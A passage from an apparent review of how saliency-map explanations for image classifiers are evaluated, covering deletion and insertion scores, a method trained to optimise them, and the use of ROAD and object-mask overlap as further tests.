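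Besides marking only the most distinctive parts of a bird, the new method works at a much finer resolution than Score-CAM, which enlarges a coarse grid. Removing many thin edges scattered over a bird may disrupt a network's predictions more than removing one smooth patch of the same area, so some of the gap in deletion scores could come from the pattern of the holes. The insertion test is somewhat reassuring, because the new method also beat its best rival there by about 13 points, and a quick recovery of the class score is harder to explain by this disruption alone.

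*Learn to Rank* gives another reason to be careful with pixel-level deletion scores. Schinagl and colleagues trained a network to produce maps that score well on deletion and insertion. Sorting pixels has no useful gradient, so they trained with a smooth approximation of it. On ViT-B/16, the resulting maps had a deletion score of 0.138 and an insertion score of 0.611, against 0.286 and 0.498 for Grad-CAM. Three further training steps on each test image improved the scores to 0.122 and 0.649.

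Schinagl and colleagues expected that training on single pixels would let the network find fine patterns that exploit weaknesses in the classifier, much as adversarial noise does. Such a map could get an excellent deletion score without showing any evidence a person would recognise. They therefore removed whole regions of random size and position during training. They still describe deletion and insertion as stand-ins for the quality of an explanation. Because the choice of replacement affects the scores, they averaged their results over black, grey and blurred replacements.

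Researchers increasingly report several tests together. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds ROAD to its insertion and deletion results because of the leakage problem, and repeats the ROAD test with three random seeds. It also treats overlap with object masks and boxes as further evidence of faithfulness, although overlap measures only localisation.
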